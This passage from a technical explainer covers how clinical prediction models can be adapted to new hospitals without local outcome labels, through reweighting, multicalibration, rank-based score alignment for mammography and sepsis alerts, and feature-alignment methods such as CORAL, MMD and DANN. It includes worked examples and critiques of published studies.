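Only 6.3% of trial participants had not finished high school, compared with 36.2% of the survey group, and 48.4% still smoked, compared with 62.4%. Matching education alone would give trial participants without a high-school diploma a weight of about 5.7 and reduce the effective sample size from 25,825 to about 10,300. That is still a large sample, and the small survey is the greater source of uncertainty. Even in a simple random sample of 189 people, a share of 36.2% has a 95% interval of about 29% to 43%, so the weight could be anywhere from 4.7 to 6.8. The effective sample size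 does not include this uncertainty.

Morrison and colleagues used the weights to estimate the model's prediction error in the target population, and the estimate was substantially higher than the error in the trial. The same weights could be used to refit the model. But the survey had no outcomes, so nobody could check the weighted results. People who volunteer for a trial may be healthier than others with the same age, education and smoking history, in which case the covariate shift assumption fails. In *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, Steingrimsson, Robertson and colleagues call the assumption untestable and propose examining how much the results would change if it were violated.

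### When the target hospital can share only averages

A hospital that cannot share patient records may still be able to share summaries, such as the average age or the percentage with diabetes. *Risk Projection for Time-to-event Outcome Leveraging Summary Statistics With Source Individual-level Data* (2020) combined summaries from a target population with individual patient records from the source population to recalibrate a colorectal cancer model.

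Entropy balancing is a common way to obtain weights from summaries. It chooses the weights closest to equal that make the source averages match the target's. In the single-test example, the hospital needs to share only the percentage of its patients who test positive, 40%, and the method returns the correct weights of 2 and 0.75.

Two hospitals can have the same average for every feature but differ in how those features combine. Suppose half the patients at each hospital are over 70 and half have diabetes. At the source, the two are unrelated, so 25% of patients have both. At the target, everyone over 70 has diabetes and nobody else does, so 50% have both. Because the averages match, entropy balancing gives every source patient a weight of 1, which leaves this difference uncorrected.

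With the method in *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (Sheng, Sun and Huang, 2026), the source hospital can choose a formula for the weights that includes interactions between features. Each average from the new hospital provides one equation for estimating the formula, and the requirement that the weights average 1 provides another. Leaving out features that hardly differ between the populations frees equations to estimate an interaction. In the simulation with the strongest interaction, a yes-or-no outcome and 1,000 patients in each population, the unweighted source average was wrong by 5.2 percentage points, entropy balancing by 1.9 and the new method by 0.1.

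Sheng and colleagues also tested the method on US breast cancer records. The source was 3,140 patients diagnosed in 2010 with a median household income above $75,000, and the target was 1,395 patients diagnosed in 2015 with a median below $40,000. The target patients were more often aged 60 or over (64.5% versus 54.6%) and had slightly larger tumours. Entropy balancing brought the estimated death rates closer to the target's actual rates, but a gap remained. When they added an interaction between age and tumour size, the 95% intervals contained the actual rates throughout the two years after diagnosis.

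They used a statistical test that needs no target outcomes to choose that interaction. The test rejected two other interactions but not this one (p = 0.26). But the summaries gave eight equations for seven unknowns, leaving only one to test the formula, so passing is weak evidence that the formula was right. The method also estimated a population's average death rate, which is easier than correcting individual risks. A source hospital could use the same weights in the recalibration procedure above, but the breast cancer results do not show how well that would work.

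### Weighting towards a meta-analysis

Developers who don't yet know where their model will be used could aim for a typical population instead of a particular hospital. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried this with models that predict whether colorectal cancer will return after surgeons remove tumours that have spread to the liver. Their patients came from six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. Among those treated with surgery alone, the share alive and free of recurrence after five years ranged from 22% at Johns Hopkins to 62% in Graz.

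An unweighted model from Johns Hopkins had an average gap between predicted and observed risk of less than 0.10 at the two hospitals with similar recurrence rates, but nearly 0.35 in Graz. To reduce such errors, Bertsimas and colleagues sorted each hospital's patients into eight bands of predicted risk. They used the average and spread of recurrence in a published meta-analysis to simulate the share of a typical population in each band. Each patient's weight was this simulated share for their band divided by the actual share of the hospital's patients in it.

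Weighting improved average calibration at the other hospitals for three of the five training groups of surgery-only patients and four of the five training groups of patients who also had chemotherapy. These improvements ranged from about 5% to more than 50% and were largest for models that were poorly calibrated without weighting. Discrimination hardly changed. Weighting by patient features as well as risk bands usually gave worse results than weighting by risk bands alone, probably because the studies in the meta-analysis reported those features inconsistently.

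The risk-band weights probably do not correct for conditional shift, although Bertsimas and colleagues present them as doing so. Patients with identical recorded features fall in the same band and get the same weight, so weighting leaves the observed recurrence rate among them unchanged. The weights more likely improved results because the models fitted some kinds of patient poorly, as in the frailty example. If one hospital's patients have fewer recurrences because of better care or unrecorded tumour genetics, these weights cannot correct for the difference.

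### Multicalibration

Developers can also try to remove the errors that make reweighting necessary. Ordinary calibration allows a 20% prediction to be too low for frail patients and too high for others, as long as the errors cancel. Multicalibration requires them to cancel under every weighting in a chosen family H:

|average over source patients of h(X) · (predicted risk − Y)| ≤ α, for every h in H

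Here h is a possible set of weights and α is the largest error allowed. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 to make predictions fairer to subgroups. *Multicalibration for Modeling Censored Survival Data with Universal Adaptability* (Ye and Li, 2024) extends it to survival times, which are incomplete for patients whose follow-up ends before the event.

Under covariate shift with overlap, the average error at a target hospital equals the w(X)-weighted average error at the source. If w belongs to H, multicalibration already limits that error to α. The developers don't need to see the target's data, and the same model meets this bound at every hospital whose weights are in H.

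The algorithm starts with any existing model and needs only its predictions. It divides labelled source patients into bands of predicted risk and fits a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to the remaining errors in each band. It then uses separate validation patients to find the band where this simple model detects the largest error, adjusts the predictions there by a small step, and repeats until no error exceeds α. In the frailty example, the original predictions are 10 points too low for frail patients and 10 points too high for the others. Weighted recalibration gave everyone 26%, whereas this algorithm would give frail patients about 30% and the others about 10%. Those risks would hold at any mix of the two groups.

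Ye and Li compared the methods in simulations with 1,000 patients. Under a mild shift, multicalibration and ordinary weighting were about equally accurate. Under a strong shift, the multicalibrated models estimated average survival well, while weighting and standard machine-learning models estimated it poorly. But the simulation suited multicalibration because the difference between the populations followed a simple formula that the algorithm's family of weights could approximate. Multicalibration's guarantee weakens if that family can't approximate the real difference.

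A larger family of weights covers more hospitals but requires more labelled source patients. A smaller α also requires more patients. In Ye and Li's bound for survival data, halving α requires roughly 4 to 16 times as many. The basic guarantee covers only the average prediction at the target. To ensure that predicted risks of 20% and 60% are both accurate there, the family must also include weights that vary with the prediction, which requires still more data. With only ten labelled dialysis patients at the source, the algorithm has too little data to correct their predicted risks reliably.

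## Realigning scores and alert thresholds without outcomes

Reweighting can't correct for acquisition shift, such as a new scanner, because it assumes that a recorded value means the same thing at both hospitals. If the shift leaves patients' scores in nearly the same order, the hospital can repair the scores by matching ranks. The patient at the 90th percentile locally gets the score found at the 90th percentile at the source hospital. This requires only scores from both hospitals, but it also assumes that the two groups of patients have the same spread of true risks, which a hospital can't confirm from the scores.

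### Matching scores by rank

Roschewitz and colleagues published this method in 2023 as unsupervised prediction alignment (UPA). Image-processing software had long used the same calculation, known as histogram matching, to standardise the brightness of pictures. UPA has three steps:

1. Run the model on a reference set of source patients and an alignment set of unlabelled target patients. For each set, calculate the cumulative distribution, which gives the share of patients at or below each score.
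2. Fit a curve made of straight segments that links each target score to the source score with the same cumulative share.
3. Use the curve to convert the score of every new target patient.

If F_S and F_T are the cumulative distributions at the source and the target, a target score s becomes

s′ = F_S⁻¹(F_T(s))

Suppose the two hospitals' scores have these invented distributions:

| Share of patients at or below the score | Source score | Target score |
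|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 80% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 97% | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Three new patients at the target hospital score 0.24, 0.36 and 0.60. The score of 0.24 lies three-fifths of the way from 0.15 to 0.30, so its cumulative share lies three-fifths of the way from 50% to 80%, at 68%. The source score at 68% lies three-fifths of the way from 0.05 to 0.10, so 0.24 becomes 0.08. In the same way, 0.36 has a cumulative share of 84% and becomes 0.14, and 0.60 has a share of 94.2% and becomes 0.32.

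With an alert threshold of 0.20, the original scores would flag all three patients and 40% of patients overall. The converted scores would flag only the third patient and 10% of patients overall, the same share as at the source. Raising the threshold to 0.45 without converting the scores would produce the same alerts. Roschewitz and colleagues prefer to convert the scores because clinicians may also use the scores themselves, for example to decide which scans to read first.

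The conversion is exact if the two patient populations are alike and the new scanner applies the same increasing function g to every score. A patient who would have scored s on the old scanner scores g(s) on the new one but keeps the same rank. So F_T(g(s)) = F_S(s), and the conversion returns s.

### Mammograms from four manufacturers

Roschewitz and colleagues trained a standard neural network on 12,285 British breast-screening cases. They then chose the threshold at which sensitivity equalled specificity in a reference set of 3,221 British cases from Hologic scanners. They used scanners from three other manufacturers to represent new hospitals. For each manufacturer, they fitted the conversion on 1,000 cases without using their labels and measured the results on 2,500 others. They repeated this 500 times.

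They summarised the results with Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A useless test scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Scanner | Country | Cases | Images with cancer | Youden's index before | Youden's index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (IMS Giotto) | Hungary | 4,152 | 1.8% | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| C (Siemens) | UK | 3,904 | 1.9% | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| D (GE Healthcare) | UK | 4,115 | 1.8% | 0.644 | 0.640 |

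On scanner B, the old threshold had become nearly unusable, and alignment brought sensitivity and specificity back to about 83% each. On scanners C and D, alignment largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity but hardly changed the index. The old threshold had traded one for the other at close to one for one, so their sum was nearly unchanged. On those two scanners, the hospital would have regained its intended balance without making fewer mistakes by this measure. Alignment also worked for a threshold set to give 90% specificity.

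Roschewitz and colleagues report calibration for one unseen scanner, where alignment lowered the ECE from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the 0.13 in the reference set. But an ECE of 0.13 is poor when only 2.5% of images show cancer. It means that most predicted risks were far too high, probably because 22.7% of the training images showed cancer. Alignment reproduces the source hospital's calibration, so this method also needs a model that was well calibrated there.

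An alignment set of 250 cases (1,000 images) was enough to restore the balance on all three scanners. With an alignment set of 500 cases, a reference set of 1,000 cases was enough for stable results. Many screening sites see 500 women within days.

Such small numbers are enough partly because the balanced threshold flags about 19% of images. With 1,000 independent images, the 95% interval around that share is about ±2.4 percentage points. It could be as wide as ±4.9 points, because four images of the same woman are not independent. A threshold meant to flag the top 1% would be much less precise, because only about ten images would score above it. The actual share flagged could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%.

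### Stained tissue and a software update

The second test used Camelyon17, a public collection of tissue images from five hospitals with different staining methods. Roschewitz and colleagues trained a network to recognise cancer in images from three of the hospitals and applied it to images from the other two. Alignment again restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity while barely changing Youden's index, which went from 0.868 to 0.864 at one hospital and from 0.859 to 0.863 at the other. Exactly half the images at every hospital showed cancer, which made the test favourable to alignment.

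The researchers also simulated a software update by sharpening the Hologic mammograms partway through a stream of 250 cases a week. The balance between sensitivity and specificity changed abruptly, then quickly recovered as UPA adapted. Each week's conversion was based on the previous two weeks' scans, so a system like this still uses the old conversion in the first week after an update, and in the second week uses one fitted to a mixture of old and new images. A hospital that knows the date of an update could pause the alerts or collect new scores before relying on the alerts.

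In two further simulations, a new scanner either gradually replaced the old one or joined it. UPA kept the balance steady by fitting a separate conversion for each machine. This suits a clinic that assigns women to machines roughly at random. If staff send women with a family history to the newer machine, those women's scores should be higher, but a separate conversion removes the difference.

### Why a real rise in disease disappears

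If a score s comes from a random target patient, its cumulative share F_T(s) is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1 (apart from ties). The converted scores therefore always have the source distribution, and two results follow:

average converted score = average source score

share of converted scores above t = 1 − F_S(t), for any threshold t

Neither right-hand side contains anything about the target hospital, so if 10% of patients had the outcome where the source model was calibrated, the converted risks will average 10% at every hospital, whatever the local rate.

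The single-test example makes the consequence plain. The 40% of target patients who test positive match the top 40% at the source, an even mix of patients with a 40% risk and patients with a 5% risk. Giving tied patients the average of the matching risks yields 22.5% for positives and 5% for negatives, in all three scenarios:

| What changed | True risks (positive, negative) | Risks after alignment | True outcomes per 1,000 | Predicted outcomes per 1,000 |
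|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of patients | 40%, 5% | 22.5%, 5% | 190 | 120 |
| Outcome rate | 83%, 28% | 22.5%, 5% | 497 | 120 |
| Assay | 22.5%, 5% | 22.5%, 5% | 120 | 120 |

Alignment is the right correction when the assay has changed. It is badly wrong when the outcome has become more common, because everyone's predicted risk should then rise, but alignment lowers it for patients who test positive.

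Alignment can also cause alerts to miss more cases when a disease is more common at the target hospital. Consider a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity that flags 17% of patients at a source hospital where 10% have the disease. If 20% have it at the target hospital and nothing else differs, the model should flag 24%, but alignment reduces this share to 17%. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width in patients with and without the disease, sensitivity falls from 80% to 67%, and the model misses about 66 cases per 1,000 patients instead of 40.

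Roschewitz and colleagues state that UPA assumes roughly the same prevalence at both hospitals. Their data met this condition only loosely, since 2.5% of reference images showed cancer and 1.8% or 1.9% of the others did. This difference hardly affects the alert threshold, because most alerts are false alarms when a disease is rare. The lower prevalence reduces the share of images that should be flagged only from about 19.0% to 18.6%. The difference has a larger effect on the predicted risks, since even with a perfectly calibrated source model, the converted odds of cancer would be about 40% too high.

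If the hospital knows its local disease rate, Roschewitz and colleagues suggest resampling the labelled reference set to match that rate before alignment. In the example where the disease rate doubles, a reference set in which 20% of patients have the disease gives the correct alert share of 24%. The converted risks would still need the prior-odds correction, because the model's scores were calibrated for a rate of 10%.

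### What the reviewers doubted

The published *Peer Review File* contains several objections about how widely the mammography result applies. One referee asked how an automated system would avoid applying UPA to the wrong kind of shift. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that hospitals should also monitor their patients' characteristics, and could wait a few days after detecting a shift before correcting it so that someone can look for other causes. If the cause is unknown, they advise against automatic recalibration.

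After another referee asked about UPA under a different shift, the researchers varied the share of cancers in the tissue images without changing the hospitals or the staining. UPA altered the scores more as the share moved further from that of the reference set. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) therefore describes UPA as a way to detect prevalence shift, although a new scanner can alter the scores just as much.

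The referee who worried about automation also pointed out that British and Hungarian women may differ in ways unrelated to the scanner. All the Hungarian images came from scanner B, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the machine from that of the country. This matters because the only large gain in Youden's index was on scanner B. Roschewitz and colleagues accepted that there might be other differences but replied that UPA had restored the balance despite them. That result is good evidence about the threshold, but it doesn't show how much of the shift in scores came from the scanner.

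The same referee doubted that a model trained on one manufacturer's images would rank patients equally well on another's. In this study it did, with an AUROC of about 0.89 on every scanner. UPA depends on this, because it keeps patients in the same order and so can't restore lost discrimination. But in *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography*, a benchmark covering four countries, other models' AUROC fell by 0.2 to 0.3 on new data, and their sensitivity at 95% specificity fell by 20 to 36 percentage points.

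When discrimination falls, alignment makes the predictions overconfident. Suppose a faulty scanner produces scores unrelated to cancer. Alignment would still give them the same distribution as the source scores, so a hospital looking at the converted distribution would see nothing unusual. In the worked example above, 3% of patients would receive a risk over 40% although their true risk was average.

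The conditions look more plausible in some cases. *Deep Learning on Histopathological Images to Predict Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk* describes a model that uses microscope slides to predict the result of Oncotype DX, a gene test on the tumour. The distribution of true test results was fairly constant across patient groups, but the distribution of the model's scores varied, and the scores tended to be too high. The researchers chose a linear rescaling, which has few parameters and so needs fewer patients than a flexible curve. However, it can't correct for a scanner or stain that distorts high and low scores differently.

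### Thresholds in working screening programmes

*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, a later study, set thresholds on deliberately unrepresentative groups of women. Using images from the wrong manufacturer's machines changed the cancer detection rate by −32% to +33%. Using women of the wrong ages changed it by −0.2% to +27%, and using the wrong mix of breast density changed it by +1% to +16%. A reference set for alignment therefore has to resemble the local women in age and breast density, or the conversion will correct for those differences as if the scanner had caused them.

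Separate thresholds for each machine can help without making the software good enough to use alone. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, which covered three devices, separate thresholds cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third. The software still performed worse than two human readers with a consensus conference, and it would have sent at least twice as many cases to that conference as the existing programme did.

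*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports an attempt to reset thresholds during live use at two screening services. The team set the first thresholds from historical data. After about two weeks, the software was recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, which was above the team's targets. The first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team adjusted the thresholds using the newly collected data, and the software's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

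A hospital can do this quickly because counting recalls requires no diagnoses. But like UPA, this method assumes that the right share of women to recall is known. The human readers' recall rates also changed between the two periods, to 4.7% at both services, and the mix of women attending varied substantially from week to week. A conversion fitted to an unusual fortnight would be skewed when applied to the next.

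### Sepsis alerts at new emergency departments

For alerts that interrupt busy staff, a hospital may care less about how many patients the model flags than about how many alerts are right. That share is the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = sensitivity × outcome rate / share of patients flagged

Matching the alert rate at a new hospital does not ensure the same positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Without outcome labels, the hospital can count the flagged patients but not how many of them have the condition. For example, if a model flags 10% of patients and catches 60% of sepsis cases, its PPV is 18% where 3% of patients have sepsis and 36% where 6% do.

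Using the same alert rate at every hospital doesn't guarantee the same sensitivity either. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version of a widely sold model from Epic, a maker of health-record software. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, institutions needed score thresholds from 14 to 37. At those thresholds, the model flagged between 4% and 17% of patients without sepsis, and the PPV ranged from 13% to 26%. Using one alert rate everywhere would have caught too few cases at some institutions and raised needless alarms at others.

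*Unsupervised Detection and Correction of Model Calibration Shift at Test-Time* (2023) took a different approach. It added a second model that estimates, from a new hospital's unlabelled data, how far the sepsis model's calibration has shifted. The study trained and tested the system on 545,089 adults in the emergency departments of three US health systems, two of which served as external validation cohorts. The aim was a PPV of 20%:

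| Validation cohort | PPV without correction | PPV with correction | False alerts per true alert, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.9% | 18.0% | 6.8, 4.6 |
| Second | 13.4% | 23.1% | 6.5, 3.3 |

The correction moved both cohorts from roughly 7 points below the target to within about 3 points of it, a useful gain for staff who have to answer the alerts. But any threshold can raise the PPV by flagging fewer patients, so a hospital should also check how many sepsis cases the new threshold misses.

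The equation above still applies when a second model estimates the PPV. Without local outcomes, that model must rely on patterns linking patient data to calibration at hospitals where the outcomes are known. Two successful transfers are encouraging, but a hospital that diagnoses sepsis differently could have similar records and a different PPV.

### Thresholds for health-record models

*Leveraging Shared Feature Representation in Cross-Domain Alignment of Decision Thresholds* (Gal, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) aligns thresholds by adjusting the model's inputs instead of converting its final scores. Its generative method uses unlabelled target records to learn features common to both hospitals, which reduces the distance between the two populations and aligns the predicted probabilities. The paper reports better-aligned thresholds on several clinical tasks with real health records and derives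 theoretical bounds on the calibration error.

A short calculation shows what such a bound has to control. Let Z be the shared features, f(Z) the predicted risk, and r_S(Z) and r_T(Z) the true risks at the source and target. Writing E_S and E_T for averages over the two hospitals' patients, the average miscalibration at the target is

E_T[f − r_T] = E_S[f − r_S] + (E_T[f − r_S] − E_S[f − r_S]) + E_T[r_S − r_T]

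The first term on the right is the model's average error at the source, which can be estimated from labelled source patients. The difference in brackets comes from differences in how the shared features are distributed at the two hospitals, and it is zero if the distributions are the same. The last term is the average difference in risk between source and target patients with the same features. Like λ in the bound on classification errors, it depends on target outcomes.

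If features have the same distribution at the source and target, the model's predictions do too, so their average stays at the source level, as it does under UPA. If 10% of source patients and 15% of target patients have the outcome, a model calibrated at the source and given perfectly matched features will underestimate the average target risk by 5 percentage points.

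## Training features that look alike across hospitals

Feature alignment changes the model itself, so it can help when a new scanner or coding system makes the model worse at telling who has the disease. Realigning scores can't, because it keeps patients in the same order. In feature alignment, developers train the model on labelled patients from the source hospital and penalise it for relying on features that differ between the source and target hospitals' records. If the hospitals differ only in how they measure patients, the remaining features should reflect the patient's condition and carry over to the target hospital. But the same penalty can make the model misclassify patients it would otherwise have got right if the outcome rate differs too.

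### One objective with different penalties

The model has two parts. A feature extractor turns a patient's record into a list of numbers, the features, and a predictor turns those features into a risk. The developers train both parts together to minimise

average prediction loss on source patients + λ · D(source features, target features)

D measures the distance between the two hospitals' features without using outcomes, and λ sets the weight of that distance in the objective. The objective omits the term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound that depends on target outcomes.

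With λ at zero, this is ordinary training on the source data. A very large λ is useless, because the extractor can bring D to zero by giving every patient the same features. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues use this extreme case in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) to show that alignment alone doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. The prediction loss rules out identical features for every patient, but it preserves only the information that helps predict outcomes at the source.

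### Matching means and covariances

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares the hospitals' covariance matrices, which record how widely each feature varies and which features rise and fall together. Inside a neural network, D is the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices, multiplied by a constant. CORAL can also work without retraining, by converting the target records:

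x′ = μ_S + C_S^(1/2) · C_T^(−1/2) · (x − μ_T)

Here μ is the mean of each feature and C is the covariance matrix, at the source (S) and the target (T). The conversion replaces the target hospital's means, spreads and correlations with the source hospital's. The model does not change, and the source hospital has to share only means and covariances.

With a single feature, this is ordinary standardisation. Suppose lactate has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 at the source hospital, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 at the target. A target reading of 5 is one standard deviation above the target mean, so it becomes 3, which is one standard deviation above the source mean.

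With two features, the correlation between them also matters. Suppose both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at both hospitals, but their correlation is 0 at the source and 0.6 at the target. Standardising each feature separately would change nothing. CORAL converts a target patient's values of 1 and 1 to 0.79 and 0.79, and values of 1 and −1 to 1.58 and −1.58, because opposite values are rarer at the target. This conversion is right if a measurement fault caused the correlation, but it distorts accurate readings if the target hospital has more patients with kidney failure, in whom creatinine and potassium rise together.

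### Maximum mean discrepancy

Two sets of features can have the same means and covariances but different distributions. Suppose a feature is −1 for half the patients at the source hospital and 1 for the other half. At the target hospital, it is −2 for an eighth of patients, 2 for another eighth, and 0 for the rest. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so CORAL measures no difference between them.

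Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) detects the difference by comparing patients in pairs. A function called a kernel gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1, commonly

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

and the penalty is

MMD² = average k within the source + average k within the target − 2 × average k across the hospitals

If the two distributions are identical, a pair from different hospitals is on average as similar as a pair from the same hospital, and the MMD is zero. In the example, with σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.57 within one hospital, 0.64 within the other and 0.53 between the two, which gives an MMD² of about 0.15.

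The result depends on the kernel width σ, because every pair looks alike when σ is very large and no pair does when it is very small. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines five kernels of different widths. It trains on batches of 128 patients. If only 1% of patients had the outcome, a batch would contain about one of them, so the penalty would mostly align patients without the outcome.

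### An adversarial hospital classifier

Instead of choosing a formula for the distance, developers can train a second network to tell the hospitals apart and use its success as the measure. The best-known version is the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled source records and a batch of unlabelled target records, and compute their features.
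2. Update the hospital classifier so that it better identifies which hospital each record came from.
3. Update the outcome predictor so that it better predicts the source patients' outcomes.
4. Update the feature extractor so that the outcome predictor does better and the hospital classifier does worse.

DANN carries out steps 2 to 4 in one pass. It reverses the sign of the hospital classifier's correction before applying it to the feature extractor, so the extractor changes in a way that hinders the classifier instead of helping it.

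When the classifier separates the hospitals almost perfectly, its ordinary loss can give the extractor almost no information about how to change. *AdaDiag* (Zhang, Chen and Bui, 2022) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which still guides the extractor when the two hospitals' features are far apart. A second network gives each patient a score, and the penalty is the largest gap it can produce between the hospitals' average scores. *AdaDiag* restricts this network's weights so that it can't widen the gap just by inflating the scores.

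A hospital classifier may do no better than chance only because it is too weak, even if the features still differ across hospitals. Training a new, larger classifier on the final features is a better check of alignment.

### Translating images into another scanner's style

Alignment can also act on the images themselves. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Mammogram Image Classification* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2020) proposed this for mammograms, using CycleGAN, a method that needs no extra annotations. CycleGAN suits the problem because it doesn't need images of the same woman from both the source and target machines, which hospitals rarely have. It trains one network to translate source images into the target's style and another to translate in the opposite direction. For each style, a further network learns to distinguish translated images from real ones, and the translators improve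 until it can't. Training also penalizes differences between an original image and the version translated into the other style and back.

The developers can then translate the labelled source images and retrain the cancer model on them, or translate each target image and run the existing model. Both options assume that translation changes the image's style but not the signs of disease. However, training also pushes translated images to match the real ones in how often tumours appear. If cancer is rarer at the target, a translator can reduce its penalty by removing some tumours, and the retrained model will learn from healthy-looking images labelled as cancer. Checking that the image can be translated back to the original is only a partial safeguard, since faint traces in the translated image may be enough to restore the tumour. Microcalcifications, tiny specks that can be an early sign of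 breast cancer, are especially easy to lose.

### Why different outcome rates force errors

Two hypothetical hospitals have 1,000 patients each. At the source hospital, 100 patients have a disease, and at the target hospital, 400 do. At both hospitals, a blood marker is high in everyone with the disease and normal in everyone else, so a model that uses the marker makes no mistakes.

The marker also reveals the hospital, because it is high in 10% of patients at one and 40% at the other. Perfect alignment removes that difference, so any model that uses the aligned features flags the same share of patients at both hospitals. If it flags the correct 100 at the source, it flags 100 at the target and misses at least 300 of the 400 cases. If it flags 400 at both, it raises at least 300 false alarms at the source. Any share in between divides the mistakes between the hospitals without reducing their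 total:

source error + target error ≥ |source outcome rate − target outcome rate| = 0.30

Zhao and colleagues proved a related bound that also covers partial alignment. Let d_Y be the distance between the two hospitals' outcome distributions and d_Z the distance between their feature distributions. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Whenever d_Y is at least as large as d_Z,

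source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

The proof goes from the source outcomes to the source predictions, then to the target predictions, then to the target outcomes. The middle step is at most d_Z because the predictions depend only on the features. The first step is at most the square root of the source error, and the last is at most the square root of the target error. So d_Y ≤ √(source error) + d_Z + √(target error), and rearranging gives the bound.

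For outcome rates of 10% and 40%, d_Y is 0.30, and with perfect alignment the bound is only 0.046. The direct count gives 0.30, so the bound is loose here, and Zhao and colleagues note that it is not always the tightest possible. The bound still applies when each hospital has its own feature extractor, or when one hospital uses an image translator, so neither approach avoids the problem.

Alignment can also fail when both hospitals have the same outcome rate. In another example from the same paper, a measurement runs from −1 to 0 at the source hospital, where patients above −½ have the outcome. At the target hospital it runs from 1 to 2, and patients below 1½ have the outcome. Half the patients at each hospital have the outcome, and the rule "between −½ and 1½" classifies everyone correctly. Adding 1 to the source values and subtracting 1 from the target values aligns them perfectly. But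 the patients with the outcome are then in the upper half of the range at the source and the lower half at the target, so any rule based on the aligned values is wrong about each value at exactly one hospital, and its error rates at the two hospitals add up to 100%.

If developers know the outcome rate at the target hospital, they can weight the source patients to match it before aligning. In the blood-marker example, each source patient with the disease would count as 0.40/0.10 = 4 patients, and each of the others as 0.60/0.90 = 0.67. Alignment would then no longer force errors. Estimating the rate from unlabelled records is harder, because the usual estimators assume that patients with the disease look the same at both hospitals, and developers use alignment when they suspect that this is untrue.

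Soe, Yamauchi and Iwata (2026), in *Adversarial domain adaptation for false-positive reduction in hospital-to-robotic echocardiographic screening*, took a model that detects abnormal heart wall motion in hospital ultrasound scans and applied it to scans made by a robot. Its specificity fell from 90.6% on hospital scans to 65.7% on 150 robotic scans from 15 healthy people. Aligning the features of the robotic scans with those of all the hospital scans would match a healthy group to a mixed one. Aligning them only with those of normal hospital scans would avoid that mismatch, but it requires knowing that all 15 people were healthy, which is outcome information. Scans from healthy people also can't show whether an adapted model still detects disease.

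Some hospitals know only some of the outcomes, such as which patients are recorded as dead but not whether the others are still alive. *Predicting Partially Observed Long-Term Outcomes with Adversarial Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation* describes a method that matches source patients without the outcome to unlabelled target patients. It also uses the known target cases to address conditional shift, which alignment based only on unlabelled records can't detect.

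### Heart failure at two health systems

Zhang, Chen and Bui tested AdaDiag on records from 27,782 patients in Boston's MIMIC-IV database and 18,736 patients at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The model read each patient's sequence of abnormal laboratory results and predicted whether doctors would diagnose heart failure for the first time at the next visit. Even after the researchers converted both hospitals' tests to a standard coding system, the hospitals shared only 139 codes, out of 272 in Boston and 1,218 at UCLA.

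AdaDiag's AUROC was 4.0% higher than that of the same network without the adversarial step when moved from Boston to UCLA, and 3.4% higher in the other direction. These are relative gains, so a 4% gain on an AUROC of 0.75 would be 0.03. Pretraining on unlabelled sequences from both hospitals raised the adversarial model's AUROC by more, 8.9% and 5.7%.

The researchers trained the model without target labels and selected it by AUROC in held-out source patients, so the study is a fair test of the discrimination a hospital without outcome labels could achieve. They evaluated the target predictions by AUROC and the area under the precision–recall curve, neither of which measures calibration. Heart failure was more common in the Boston data, so a model calibrated there and moved to UCLA with well-aligned features would probably overestimate risk.

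### Choosing a model on the test patients

The method of Hu and colleagues, called ExtraCare, gives information about the hospital a place of its own. It uses MMD to align the features that predict the outcome, and separates out a remainder that it trains to identify where the patient came from. The researchers tested it across US regions in the eICU intensive-care database, and across time in OCHIN, a collection of records from clinics in more than 40 states. The AUROCs for predicting heart failure at the next visit were:

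| Method | eICU, new region | OCHIN, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training on the source | 0.845 | 0.914 |
| Adversarial alignment (DANN) | 0.854 | 0.928 |
| A variant of MMD | 0.865 | 0.921 |
| ExtraCare | 0.919 | 0.955 |
| Training on target labels | 0.925 | 0.972 |

ExtraCare appears to close 90% of the gap between plain training and training on target labels in eICU, and 70% in OCHIN. But the researchers saved ExtraCare after each of 30 training rounds and kept the version with the highest F1 score on the target test patients, whereas they chose the competing models using source patients. ExtraCare therefore benefited from target outcomes that were not used to select the competing models and that a hospital without labels would not have.

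This kind of choice can produce an apparent improvement by chance. If 30 versions were equally good and their test scores varied independently with a standard deviation of one point, the best would score about two points above the average. Successive versions of one network are similar, so the effect is usually smaller, but its size here is unknown. The gains of 0.7 to 2.0 points for the two standard methods are a better guide to what alignment achieves without labels. For heart failure, the researchers measured AUROC and F1 but not calibration.

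### When "domain adaptation" includes target labels

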